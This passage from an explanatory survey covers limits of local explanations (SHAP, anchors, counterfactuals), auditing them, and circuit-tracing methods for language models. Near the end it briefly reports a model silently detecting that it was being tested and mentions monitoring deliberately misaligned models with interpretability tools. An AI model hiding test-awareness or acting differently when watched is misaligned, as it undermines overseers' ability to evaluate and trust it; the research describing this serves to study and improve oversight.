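| Recidivism | 15 | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| COMPAS | 11 | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit | 21 | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

A guarantee can therefore require a longer rule. On the German credit data, a rule with two conditions grows to nine, so it applies to fewer applicants and is harder to read.

The check is stricter than the theorem requires, because a single counterexample fails a rule even if no such person could exist. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) repeated this kind of test after excluding impossible combinations of features. Some counterexamples disappeared, but on most datasets some anchors were still wrong. An anchor with a stated precision of only 95% should also be allowed some exceptions. However, *Automated Explanation Selection for Scientific Discovery* (2024) cites a formal analysis that found Anchor's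 precision estimates unrealistically high.

### Collecting many explanations

Günther and colleagues prove that in nearly all cases where one explanation is uninformative, any finite number of them is too. In those cases, a group of applicants would learn nothing more by pooling their explanations. Each explanation restricts the model only on a tiny part of the input space, or restricts only an average, which the model's outputs elsewhere can offset. A complex model can therefore fit all the explanations and still produce any outputs on a new sample.

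Two overlapping anchors can together reveal predictions that neither reveals alone. Suppose one anchor covers 1,000 people in a population with a precision of 98%, so 20 of them are exceptions who do not get the stated decision. A second anchor for the same decision covers 400 of those people with a precision of 95%, so it also has 20 exceptions. These must be the same 20 people, so the other 600 people covered by the first anchor all get the stated decision. This works only if the published precisions are exact, but in practice they are estimates.

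### How far the theorems reach

The negative theorem's premise of unlimited complexity is strong, since no bank uses a tree of unlimited depth. Any depth limit that the applicant knows about makes SHAP and anchors informative for trees, but a very high limit helps only in theory. Fifty trees of depth 3 can be combined into one tree with a depth of at most 150, which could have up to 2^150 leaves. The proof that SHAP is informative relies on a sample that uses every leaf, and no real sample could cover that many. For models of realistic size, neither the negative nor the positive theorem settles how much an explanation reveals.

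The SHAP proof also depends on the assumption of continuous features. It requires that sampled applicants not share a value with the applicant being explained, which they often would if the features were yes-or-no.

"Informative" is also a weak requirement because, as in the loan example, an explanation can meet it by giving certainty about even a tiny region. Failing it is therefore serious, since the explanation then gives no certain answer to any question about a random sample of predictions.

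The test is strict in that it counts only what an explanation rules out with certainty. Suppose the outputs of half the models a bank might use roughly follow x, where x is the input, and the outputs of the other half roughly follow 1 − x. In 1% of each half, a wiggle, which can be arbitrarily narrow, reverses the slope at the input being explained. The gradient is then uninformative under the definition, even though someone who sees a slope of +1 can be 99% sure that the output generally rises with x. Günther and colleagues leave a probabilistic version of the test to future work. It would need an estimate of how common these wiggles are in trained models.

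Training may produce models that are smoother than their class requires. Some evidence comes from image recognition, where networks trained to withstand small malicious changes to their inputs often have interpretable gradients, while those of ordinary networks look noisy. But SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in the experiments that Bilodeau and colleagues ran on small trained networks. Günther and colleagues also show a random forest whose decision changes after a slight move away from the counterfactual.

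Smoothness also helps only if the recipient knows about it. A gradient becomes informative when the provider states a radius around the input and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within that radius, even if the model's behavior elsewhere is unrestricted. Explanation cards apply the same idea to SHAP values and counterfactuals. In both cases, the recipient has to trust the provider's statement about the model.

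### Checking explanations from outside

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, studied whether outsiders could check local explanations. They treat an explanation as a region around the input and a simple rule meant to match the model within that region. For an anchor, the rule is a constant decision, and for LIME or a gradient it is roughly a linear formula. SHAP does not fit this description because it specifies no region.

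An auditor, such as a campaign group that collects letters from applicants, sees a random sample of people with their decisions and explanations. The auditor wants to estimate how many explanations are bad. An explanation is bad if its rule contradicts the model for more than a chosen share of the people in the explanation's region. The obvious method is to find the other people in the sample who fall in each region and count how many of their decisions contradict the rule.

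The number of people an auditor needs to sample is roughly proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the share of the population in the smallest region. If a region contains one person in a million, a sample of 100,000 will probably include nobody else from it. Auditors cannot always solve this problem by combining weak evidence from many regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct models and explanations for which sampling a few people per region reveals nothing about the share of bad explanations.

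The region an explanation covers can be extremely small when there are many features. In one example, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear explanation either contradicts the model on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, this limit is less than a billionth of the data.

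Anchors for tables of data are much easier to check. In the simulations by Ribeiro and colleagues, anchors for the census models covered about 8% to 11% of people on average, so around 100 people in a sample of 1,000 would match a typical anchor.

These limits apply to auditors who see only a random sample. An auditor who can run the model could invent thousands of applications inside one region and check them all. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that outsiders need this kind of access, or access to the model itself, to verify explanations of complex models.

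Even a successful audit would show only that the explanation predicts the model's decisions, not that it gives the correct reasons for them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin argues that COMPAS may use only age, criminal history and other features that are correlated with race. A rule based on race could then match many of the scores without describing how COMPAS calculates them.

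### Interpretable models or explained ones

Rudin would avoid these problems by making serious decisions with interpretable models, which are simple enough for people to follow. One of her examples is a list of three rules that the CORELS algorithm learned from Florida data. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of those entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake.

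A defendant who sees this list can work out the model's prediction for anybody, not only their own. Anyone reading the list can also easily see what it leaves out, such as the seriousness of the current charge, which a judge may want to consider separately.

Rudin also argues that explanations of complex models "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it. This is a good objection to a surrogate for the whole model, but a statement about one case can be exactly true. For example, a bank can correctly tell an applicant that a balance of $14,000 would have led to approval. But the theorems show that such a statement can be true and still leave every other prediction undetermined. This limitation supports Rudin's conclusion for decisions about individuals, where people plan their savings or appeals around what they think an explanation implies.

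However, the theorems do not show that a model has to be interpretable. The slope of a neural network with a million weights could change slowly everywhere. Nobody could understand the network by reading its weights, but its gradients would be informative to anyone who knew a limit on how fast the slope changes. A lender could therefore keep a complex model if it could prove such a limit and let an independent auditor confirm it. When an interpretable model is equally accurate, using it would usually be simpler.

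How often that happens is disputed. Rudin argues that complex models have little or no advantage on tables of meaningful features. When she worked on predicting electrical failures in New York, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Understanding the results led to larger improvements because it exposed errors in the data. She proposes banning complex models from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists, or at least requiring companies to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. She acknowledges that interpretable models take more expertise and computation to build, and that companies can earn more from secret models.

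Her case is weaker for text and images because, as Ribeiro and colleagues point out, almost no interpretable rule-based system is suitable for them. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) adds that some organisations depend on old or inaccessible systems, which they can only explain after the fact. It also cites a study of two public policy areas in which interpretable models were not necessarily easier to explain than complex ones.

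The theorems matter least in debugging and exploration, where engineers can run the model to check whatever an explanation suggests. In one example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a system answered questions about a photograph of a dog. When asked "What animal is featured in this picture?", it answered "dog", and the anchor for this answer was the single word "What". The system also answered "dog" when asked what floor was featured.

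Rudin objects that a faulty explanation leaves engineers with two models to troubleshoot instead of one. But she accepts that explanations can expose serious faults. For example, one neural network for reading X-rays had learned to use the word "portable", which was printed on some images and indicated the type of machine. She writes that an interpretable model, or even an explained one, would have revealed this reliance.

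## Language models: circuits traced for a single prompt

Anyone with full access to a language model can record every number it computes while answering a prompt. Researchers can then explain the answer by identifying the internal components that produced it, instead of ranking the words of the prompt. But a model has far too many connections for anyone to read, so researchers include only some of them in a circuit, and the circuit for a single prompt depends heavily on how they choose them.

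### How a transformer passes information along

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. These lists go through a series of layers, each of which adds to the numbers. After the last layer, the model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities.

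Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, then copies in a mixture of their information according to those weights. These weights form the head's attention pattern. The MLP is a small neural network that processes each token's list of numbers separately.

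Because components only add to the lists, a later component receives the sum of everything the earlier ones added. Researchers can draw the model as a graph, with an edge from each component to every later one that receives its output. GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP. Two of a head's three inputs set its attention pattern and the third supplies the information to copy, so each earlier component has three edges to that head. The graph has 32,491 edges in total, including those from the original token lists and those into the final logits.

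### Activation patching and edge scores

Suppose a sentence says that Amy and Laura got a snack, and ends with "Laura decided to give it to". The natural next word is "Amy". This task is called indirect object identification (IOI). To find the edges that matter, researchers also need a corrupted prompt, in which a third name, Nicholas, replaces the second "Laura" so that nothing in the sentence favours Amy over Laura.

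Activation patching then takes three steps:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and record L, the logit for "Amy" minus the logit for "Laura".
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the signal e′ on every edge.
3. Run it on the original prompt again, but replace the signal on one edge, e, with e′.

The score of the edge is the change in L:

aₑ = L(M(q | do(e ← e′))) − L(M(q))

Here M is the model, q is the original prompt, and "do" marks the replacement. If L is 3 on the original prompt and patching an edge lowers it to 1, the edge has a score of −2 and probably helped produce "Amy".

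Patching the edges one at a time is slow. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, report that one such method took about five hours to find a circuit for a single IOI prompt in GPT-2 Large. Faster methods estimate all the scores at once with integrated gradients, using the corrupted prompt as the baseline:

aₑ ≈ (e − e′)ᵀ · (1/m) Σ ∇ₑL(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)), summing over k from 1 to m

z and z′ are the token lists for the two prompts, and m is the number of steps between them. This version reverses the sign, so edges that help the answer get positive scores. EAP-IG, the method that Wu and Barez build on, scored the edges in under ten seconds.

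A circuit limited to N edges usually consists of the N highest-scoring edges. To test it, researchers run the model with the original signals on those edges and the corrupted signals on all the others, then compare L with its original value.

The choice of corrupted prompt affects the explanation, as the choice of baseline does for SHAP. For multiple-choice prompts, Wu and Barez replace the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" and keep the options, so their circuits contain edges that relate the question to the options. An earlier benchmark kept the question and changed the labels A, B, C and D to 1, 2, 3 and 4, so its circuits mainly contain edges for matching labels. Either circuit could be presented as the explanation for the same answer.

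Scoring edges one at a time also misses their combined effects. If two edges carry the same information and the model needs only one of them, patching either edge alone leaves L unchanged. Both edges then score zero and the circuit omits them, even though patching both together would change the answer.

### Circuits for one prompt do worse on that prompt

Most earlier work averaged the edge scores over many prompts that require the same skill. Wu and Barez call the result a capability circuit, and a circuit for a single prompt a query circuit. In GPT-2 Small, query circuits did worse than a capability circuit of the same size, even though no other prompt influenced them. With 1,000 edges, about 3% of the total, query circuits recovered on average less than 50% of the model's performance on their own prompts, while the capability circuit recovered about 65% over the whole IOI task. The two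 figures are not quite the same measure, since the first is an average over separate prompts, but the gap is large.

Wu and Barez blame noisy gradients and scoring that ignores combinations of edges. On any one prompt, an irrelevant edge can get a high score by chance. Averaging over many prompts reduces this effect, but a query circuit uses part of its edge budget on such edges. LIME similarly fits chance patterns when it has too few altered copies of the input.

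Harder questions made the problem worse. The researchers tested Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on astronomy questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Query circuits needed about 100,000 of the model's 386,713 edges to do better than edges picked at random. Increasing the integration steps to 1,000 did not help, because a more exact estimate of each edge's separate effect still does not capture the edges' combined effects.

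### Measuring the match between circuit and model

The usual measure, the Normalized Faithfulness Score (NFS), is the share of the model's performance that the circuit recovers:

NFS = (L(C) − L(M(q′))) / (L(M(q)) − L(M(q′)))

L(C) is the circuit's result on the original prompt, and q′ is the corrupted prompt. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the model, and 0 means that it does no better than the model does on the corrupted prompt. But on ordinary exam questions the score often falls outside this range. Wu and Barez therefore propose Normalized Deviation Faithfulness (NDF), which penalises a circuit for differing from the model in either direction:

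NDF = 1 − min( |L(M(q)) − L(C)| / |L(M(q)) − L(M(q′))|, 1 )

The table shows one of their examples, a marketing question with a circuit of 5,000 edges. L is now the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the other three.

| L, model on original prompt | L, model on corrupted prompt | L, circuit | NFS | NDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |

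The model gives the correct option slightly less probability than the average wrong one, while the circuit gives it more. The circuit recovered 215% of the model's performance under the old score. The new score is zero because the circuit differs from the model by 0.14, more than the 0.12 gap between the two prompts. Zero is more sensible, since an explanation of a model should also reproduce its mistakes.

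The new score still depends on the corrupted prompt. In another example, the gap between the prompts was 0.43, so a difference of 0.14 would have given an NDF of 0.67. Random circuits also score about 0.1 to 0.2 on multiple-choice questions, so a useful circuit has to score clearly higher.

### Best-of-N: picking a winner from ten circuits

Wu and Barez noticed that the circuit built from a prompt could fail on that prompt while circuits built from rewordings of it succeeded. Their best-of-N method makes use of this. A language model first writes nine paraphrases of the question. EAP-IG scores the edges separately for each of the ten wordings, and the highest-scoring edges for each wording form a circuit. The method then runs all ten circuits on the original prompt and keeps the one with the highest NDF. (For IOI, other sentences from the same dataset, with different names, serve as paraphrases.)

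On MMLU questions, circuits chosen in this way reached an average NDF of 0.6 with 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the model's edges. The single-query method needed 200,000 edges, or 51.7%, to match that score. In the larger Llama-3-8B-Instruct, circuits with 5,000 edges reached an NDF of 0.4, and the single-query method could not match this with 300,000 edges.

Averaging the edge scores over the ten wordings did no better than using the original alone, perhaps because averaging lowered the scores of edges that matter only for the original wording. The improvement therefore came from building separate circuits and choosing between them. This takes about 132 seconds per astronomy question, compared with 9.5 seconds for the single-query method. Wu and Barez also describe two shortcuts that combine edges from circuits already found to make circuits of other sizes. The resulting circuits were less faithful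 than those from a full search but better than those from the single-query method.

### Does the winning circuit overfit?

Best-of-N selects the circuit that scores highest on the prompt it is supposed to explain. This inflates the winning score even when the circuits' scores differ only by luck. If ten circuits had scores spread randomly and evenly between 0 and 1, their average score would be 0.5, but the best of the ten would score 0.91 on average.

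The winner's score correctly measures how closely that circuit matches the model on that prompt, but it may not hold if the wording changes slightly. A circuit built from a paraphrase gets only a partly independent test, because the original wording is not used to score its edges but is used to choose the winner. Wu and Barez report no test of the winners on wordings that were kept out of the selection. Such a test would be easy to run, for instance by choosing the circuit with five wordings and measuring its NDF on five others.

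Their other experiments give some indirect evidence. When they picked the best of ten random circuits, its NDF stayed near 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges, so selection alone cannot explain a score of 0.6 with 5,000 edges. They also made variants of the original circuit by adding random noise to its edge scores, or by replacing 10% or 30% of its edges at random. Picking the best of these variants yielded some small circuits that scored well on astronomy questions. Paraphrases worked better, but part of their benefit probably comes from having several slightly different circuits to choose from.

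The circuits for different wordings also overlap. For one randomly chosen IOI prompt, the researchers compared seven circuits with a budget of 500 edges: the capability circuit, the circuit from the original wording, and five from paraphrases. All seven shared 66 edges. Seven random sets of 500 edges would almost never share even one, so the scoring method selects some edges consistently. However, the shared edges make up only about 13% of each circuit, and all seven circuits came from the same scoring method, which could produce the same error each time.

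Another 23 edges appeared in every circuit except the one from the original wording. Someone who traced only the original prompt would have missed them. Noise in the scores may have pushed them out of that circuit, or they may not be necessary for this sentence. Patching all 23 together on the original prompt would help show which.

Wu and Barez also tested whether circuits with a high NDF are more useful for changing the model's behaviour. They took prompts such as "The doctor said that", after which GPT-2 Small strongly favours one gender. They built ten circuits for each prompt and kept the 32 prompts whose best circuit had an NDF above 0.8. They then used sparse autoencoders, which break down a component's activity into features that people can often interpret, to look for gender-related features in the best and worst circuits. Setting these features to zero reduced the bias by an average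 of 0.81 logits for the best circuits and 0.23 for the worst.

This is good evidence that NDF measures more than luck, because the selection did not use the gender features. But the effect on probability was small. Removing the features that the best circuits pointed to reduced the gap between "he" and "she" from 0.54 to 0.48, leaving nearly nine-tenths of the bias. With the worst circuits, the gap fell by only 0.01.

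The researchers also tested keeping only the edges outside each circuit, but this was less informative. The NDF was low, which suggests that the circuit is necessary. However, it was low for every method, including those whose circuits also scored badly by themselves, so this test cannot show that the top-scoring methods are better.

### Attribution graphs and the replacement model

A list of 5,000 edges is too long to read, and knowing that an edge between two heads matters does not show what information it carries. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with attribution graphs, whose main nodes are features that people can often label, such as "Michael Jordan" or "say a sport". Researchers at Anthropic used this method in the Dallas example, where they found a "Texas" step between "Dallas" and "Austin".

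The method starts by training a more readable substitute for the model's MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the token lists at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training minimises

Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ · (penalty for active features), summing over layers

where y is the real output of an MLP, ŷ is the transcoder's reconstruction of it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps most features inactive on any given token, which makes the active ones easier to label.

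The replacement model is the original model with transcoder features in place of its MLPs. For a small 18-layer test model, the best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The set excluded prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher.

To explain one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues adjust the replacement model so that its output exactly matches the original model's. At each layer and token, they add an error node equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the reconstruction. If the MLP outputs 10 and the features account for 7, the error node adds 3. They also fix the attention patterns, and the factors used to rescale each token's list of numbers, at their values for this prompt. These adjustments guarantee the match, so it is not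 evidence that the replacement model reaches its answer in the same way as the original.

With these quantities fixed, the direct effect of a feature s on a later feature t is a simple product:

A(s → t) = aₛ · w(s → t)

aₛ is the activity of the first feature on this prompt, and w is the total weight of the paths between the two. The edges into a feature add up to its input, so a researcher can read off what made it active. A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes while explaining about 20% less of the behaviour. This still leaves hundreds of nodes, which researchers then group by hand under shared labels.

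### What the graph leaves out

Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the graph does not show what produced them. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph also shows what information moved between tokens but not why. In one example, the model had to complete an acronym for the invented "National Digital Analytics Group", and the prompt already contained the N. The graph traces the answer "DAG" back to the last three words of the name but shows hardly any influence from "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mainly affects the attention patterns, which the graph does not explain.

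Researchers check the graphs by changing features in the real model. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph contains separate paths for the last digit and for the approximate size of the answer. When the researchers reversed the features for a number ending in 6, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same logic, reversing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. Most of these experiments agreed with the graphs at least roughly. But the researchers kept the attention patterns fixed, so the experiments could not detect effects that work through attention.

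Anthropic estimates that the method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of prompts. The researchers based this estimate on how well they felt they understood each graph, so they could have counted a plausible but incorrect story as a success. They published examples only from the prompts they counted as successes.

### Testing the labels on other prompts

Anthropic released tools (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025) that let other groups build attribution graphs for openly available models and test them on many more prompts. Some of these tests show why a single prompt is not enough to label a feature. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) describes a feature that was most active on the word "is" in a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Based on that prompt alone, the feature could be a detector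 for the word "is". On five related prompts, it was also active on "the" and "as", but mostly just before the word "capital". Birardi and Paulo concluded that the feature prepares the model to say "capital".

Their method, first published in 2025, tests each feature in a graph on several related prompts and groups features that behave alike. To check the groups, they suppressed those for one answer and amplified those for another. For example, they replaced the features for Dallas, Texas and Austin with those for a city in another state, and looked at whether the model named the other state's capital. In all, they ran 44,596 interventions on the model Gemma-2-2B.

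| Subject | Swaps | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals of US states | 2,450 | 72.8% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 41.7% |
| Painters of pictures | 90 | 18.9% |

Random groups of features succeeded in only 0.7% of the swaps between states. Influence alone did not explain the result either. In 49 swaps from other states to Texas, the automatic groups succeeded 40 times and groups labelled by people succeeded 38 times. The most influential features, chosen regardless of label, succeeded at most 6 times. These tests are stronger than tests with fixed attention because they let the model's attention patterns change.

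Birardi and Paulo developed their rules on the state capitals, so the other subjects show how well the rules generalize. The rules worked well for books and poorly for paintings. The success rates are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried seven combinations of groups for each swap, adjusted the strength of the amplification, and counted the swap as successful if any version worked. They ran a similar search for the random groups. A successful swap shows that amplifying the features, often by a factor of 20, can redirect the answer, but their influence at normal strength may be much smaller.

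In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) tested whether a step like "Texas" appears reliably across similar questions. They wrote 100 prompts about capitals, half with a US state as the unstated step and half with a country, and had a language model group and label the features. It found the unstated step in 97 prompts. In two others, the features were present but the language model did not group them, and in the last, the pruned graph did not contain them. The correct answer became less probable when they suppressed the step and more probable when they amplified it.

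This is good evidence that the step in the Dallas example was not an accident of one prompt. But the questions all had the same structure, and the researchers already knew which step to look for. On arithmetic, the automatic labels were too coarse to show the known internal steps. The researchers also traced 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, used a language model to pick the ten most promising graphs, then read those ten and found two interesting. The method seems better at confirming a known pattern than at showing whether an unfamiliar graph is complete.

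### Concepts the model represents but does not mention

An attribution graph normally explains the next token, so it can omit information that the model has detected but does not express. For example, if a prompt quotes an abusive message from a harassment report and the model correctly predicts that the platform "removed" it, the graph explains "removed" but may not show how the model detected the abuse.

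Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, build graphs for concepts instead of tokens. They first train a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept such as toxicity from the model's internal activity:

S = θᵀx

Here x is the token's list of numbers at one layer, θ is the probe's weights, and S is the probe's score. The method then traces S back through the model as an ordinary graph traces a logit.

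For toxicity in Gemma-2-2B, removing the features found only in the concept graph lowered the probe's average score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing the next token on any prompt. Removing the features found only in the ordinary graph changed the next token every time but changed the score by 0.7. The separation between effects on the score and on the next token was less clear for truthfulness, where removing the concept features changed the next token in 25% of cases.

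Some separation was to be expected, because the researchers chose each set of features for its influence on one target and excluded those also in the graph for the other. Still, the experiment shows that a graph for the next token can leave out most of what a safety reviewer wants to know. The remedy requires the reviewer to name the concept in advance and train a probe for it, so it would not catch a problem nobody thought to look for.

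### A single extra word

Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt PerturbAItions*, added one word to the end of science, mathematics and general knowledge questions. The words included "please", insults and irrelevant words such as "banana". With an irrelevant word, Gemma-2-2B's accuracy fell from 24.4% to 15.7%. In attribution graphs for three small models, extra words, insults most of all, increased the activity and influence of nodes sensitive to wording and reduced the influence of nodes involved in the core reasoning.

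Part of this instability comes from the model itself, so a faithful graph should reflect it. The models also had to answer in a single token, and when they could answer freely, the effects on accuracy were smaller and mostly not statistically significant. But a graph for one wording is still weak evidence about another, even if people would consider the two prompts equivalent. An auditor making a claim about a question in general would need to trace several wordings of it.

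### Translating activations into text

Another approach replaces the graph with a written description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model to work together. The first receives an activation, the list of numbers that the original model holds for a token at some layer, and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original:

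activation → text → reconstructed activation

A description can pass this test without being true. Suppose the first copy writes "French poetry" whenever the activation concerns cheese, and the second learns to turn "French poetry" back into the activation for cheese. The reconstruction would be perfect, but the description would mislead a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that training does not directly reward descriptions for being readable or faithful. They start both copies from the original language model, which probably makes such a code less likely but does not rule it out.

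In tests on three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative as training went on. For instance, they revealed facts about a user that the model could infer from the conversation, such as the user's occupation. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, descriptions indicated that the model had detected that it was being tested, although its answers did not mention this. The researchers confirmed their main examples with other methods. They also found that AI agents given the tool were better at finding out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model than agents without it.

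These results support using descriptions as leads to check. A description is easier to read than a graph with hundreds of nodes, but that also makes it easier to believe. It does not list the components that produced the activation, so someone who doubts it has to test it another way, for example by changing the prompt.

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully decomposing models into understandable parts, but now gives priority to work that can help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output may reveal less. Anthropic already uses tools that turn activations into text as a basis for monitoring its models in production, but as of December 2026 Lindsey considered them not reliable enough to be the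 main safeguard.

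## Language models: whether different circuits mean different mechanisms

Researchers who trace a circuit twice with slightly different prompts or settings often get two different sets of edges. The model may do the task in two ways, or the tracing may be unreliable. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) started with the effect of one edge on one prompt, the smallest part of a circuit, and found that even this varies a great deal.

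### How much an edge's effect varies

GPT-2 Small is small enough for researchers to patch every edge in turn and measure the effects exactly. For each edge, Méloux and colleagues then calculated the coefficient of variation:

CV = σ/|μ|

Here μ is the edge's average effect over many prompts and σ is the standard deviation. Suppose patching an edge lowers the model's score for the right answer by 1 on half the prompts and by 3 on the other half. The average is 2, the standard deviation is 1 and the CV is 0.5. That CV was typical of the exact effects. With edge attribution patching (EAP), a fast method that estimates each effect from a single gradient, the CV was often above 1. If EAP estimated the effects in this example as −1 and 5, the average would still be 2, but the CV would be 1.5, and the edge would seem to lower the right answer's score on half the prompts.

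The exact effect varies across prompts because the edge matters more on some prompts than on others, not because of measurement error. EAP's approximation adds further variation, and someone with an estimate for only one prompt cannot separate the two sources of variation.

Averaging over prompts helps. With a CV of 1, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10%. But a circuit includes only the edges that pass a cut-off, and when many edges have similar averages, small errors change which ones pass. To measure this effect, Méloux and colleagues resampled their prompts 100 times and traced a circuit from each sample with EAP-IG, the more careful version of EAP. Across three models and three tasks, pairs of circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.561. Two circuits of 100 edges with that index share about 72 edges.

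Paraphrasing the prompts gave an index of 0.799, or about 89 shared edges. This does not show that wording matters less than sampling, because each resampled set contained only about 63% of the original prompts, some of them repeated, and the paraphrasing experiment left out one of the three tasks.

Other settings produced almost entirely different circuits. The researchers ran seven versions of the method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and compared each circuit with the most typical of the seven. The lowest index was 0.086 on a task about naming a later year, and 0.071 on IOI, where the model works out who receives the snack. But these circuits were tiny. The first pair had 10 and 28 edges, which implies that they shared three, and the second had 9 and 6, which implies that they shared one. The IOI circuits also gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so the differences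 between them are weak evidence about how the model does the task.

A circuit is non-identifiable if even unlimited data could not distinguish it from the alternatives. Méloux and colleagues write that their results are consistent with non-identifiability but do not prove it, because more prompts or better estimates might remove some of the variation. They recommend resampling the prompts at least 100 times and reporting the average overlap, and they tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if that average is at least 0.8. Their overlap index counts every edge equally, so it could miss a stable core if the minor edges around it vary.

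More accurate estimates of each edge's contribution often make circuits more consistent. Suppose an edge's signal rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of the path from the corrupted prompt to the original, then stays at 1. The slope of the model's output with respect to that signal is 2 in the first half and 0 in the second. The edge's true contribution is 2, but EAP-IG multiplies the total change in the signal by the average slope and gives 1 × 1 = 1. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, multiply the slope at each step by the change at that step, which gives 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2. With their method, circuits from fresh samples of the same prompts overlapped at least as much as with EAP-IG, and often more.

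### Different edges, same behaviour

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits with different edges also do different things. Their main task was copying. The model sees six words, then ten unrelated words, then the first five words again, and must produce the sixth. The rule is the same whether the words are common or rare. They traced circuits for four bands of word frequency and a mixed control, three times each, in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for a total of 75 circuits. They used ACDC, a method that removes edges one at a time as long as the model's output barely changes.

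In every model, circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. The average indices in the largest model were 0.385 and 0.366. The difference was statistically reliable, and someone who compared only the edges might have concluded that the model copies rare and common words differently.

The transfer test starts with the edges that all five conditions share and adds the edges found in only one of them. If the added edges did something special for rare words, they should raise accuracy on rare words much more than on common ones. The result is a ratio:

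transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions ÷ gain on the edges' own condition

In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own condition and by 0.733 on the others, an efficiency of 97%. The lowest efficiency was 81%, in the smallest model, which was already poor at the task. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. The edges common to all five were not enough to do so, and recovered only 14% in the largest model.

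The researchers also swapped the full model's internal activity between prompts from different bands, at the position where the model predicts the answer. In all but the smallest model, the answer followed the swapped-in activity at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as it did for swaps within a band. This test does not depend on ACDC, so it is good evidence that the model itself treats the bands alike.

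Whole circuits were less interchangeable than these results suggest. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92.1% accuracy on the two more common bands, but circuits from the more common bands reached only 71.7% on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to size, since the circuits for rarer words kept more edges. That is plausible, because the gap reversed in four of the five models on a grammar task where those circuits were not consistently larger. Even so, a circuit traced only on common words would often fail on rare ones.

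To check that the transfer test could detect different mechanisms, the researchers also tried it on models known to have two. They trained small transformers on a task in which the first token determined whether the model should copy an answer from the prompt or ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. In six models, disabling the attention heads in the upper three layers damaged copying but not use of the table, while disabling the MLPs in those layers damaged use of the table but not copying. In these models, the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, with an average transfer efficiency of −0.06. Circuits for different rules had a Jaccard index of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated circuits for the same rule. The test can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are as clearly divided as these.

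A coarser test of circuits would have hidden much of this, because it can make an incomplete circuit look almost perfect. Many studies use such a test, which keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. If a head has 100 outgoing edges and the circuit includes two of them, all 100 keep working. For the edges common to all five conditions in the largest model, accuracy was about 0.97 on the coarse test but 0.12 when only the selected edges worked.

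The tracing method also matters. In all but the smallest model, EAP-IG's circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC's circuits with the same number of edges. EAP-IG scores each edge separately, so its highest-scoring edges may not connect into a working path.

### Searching for alternative circuits

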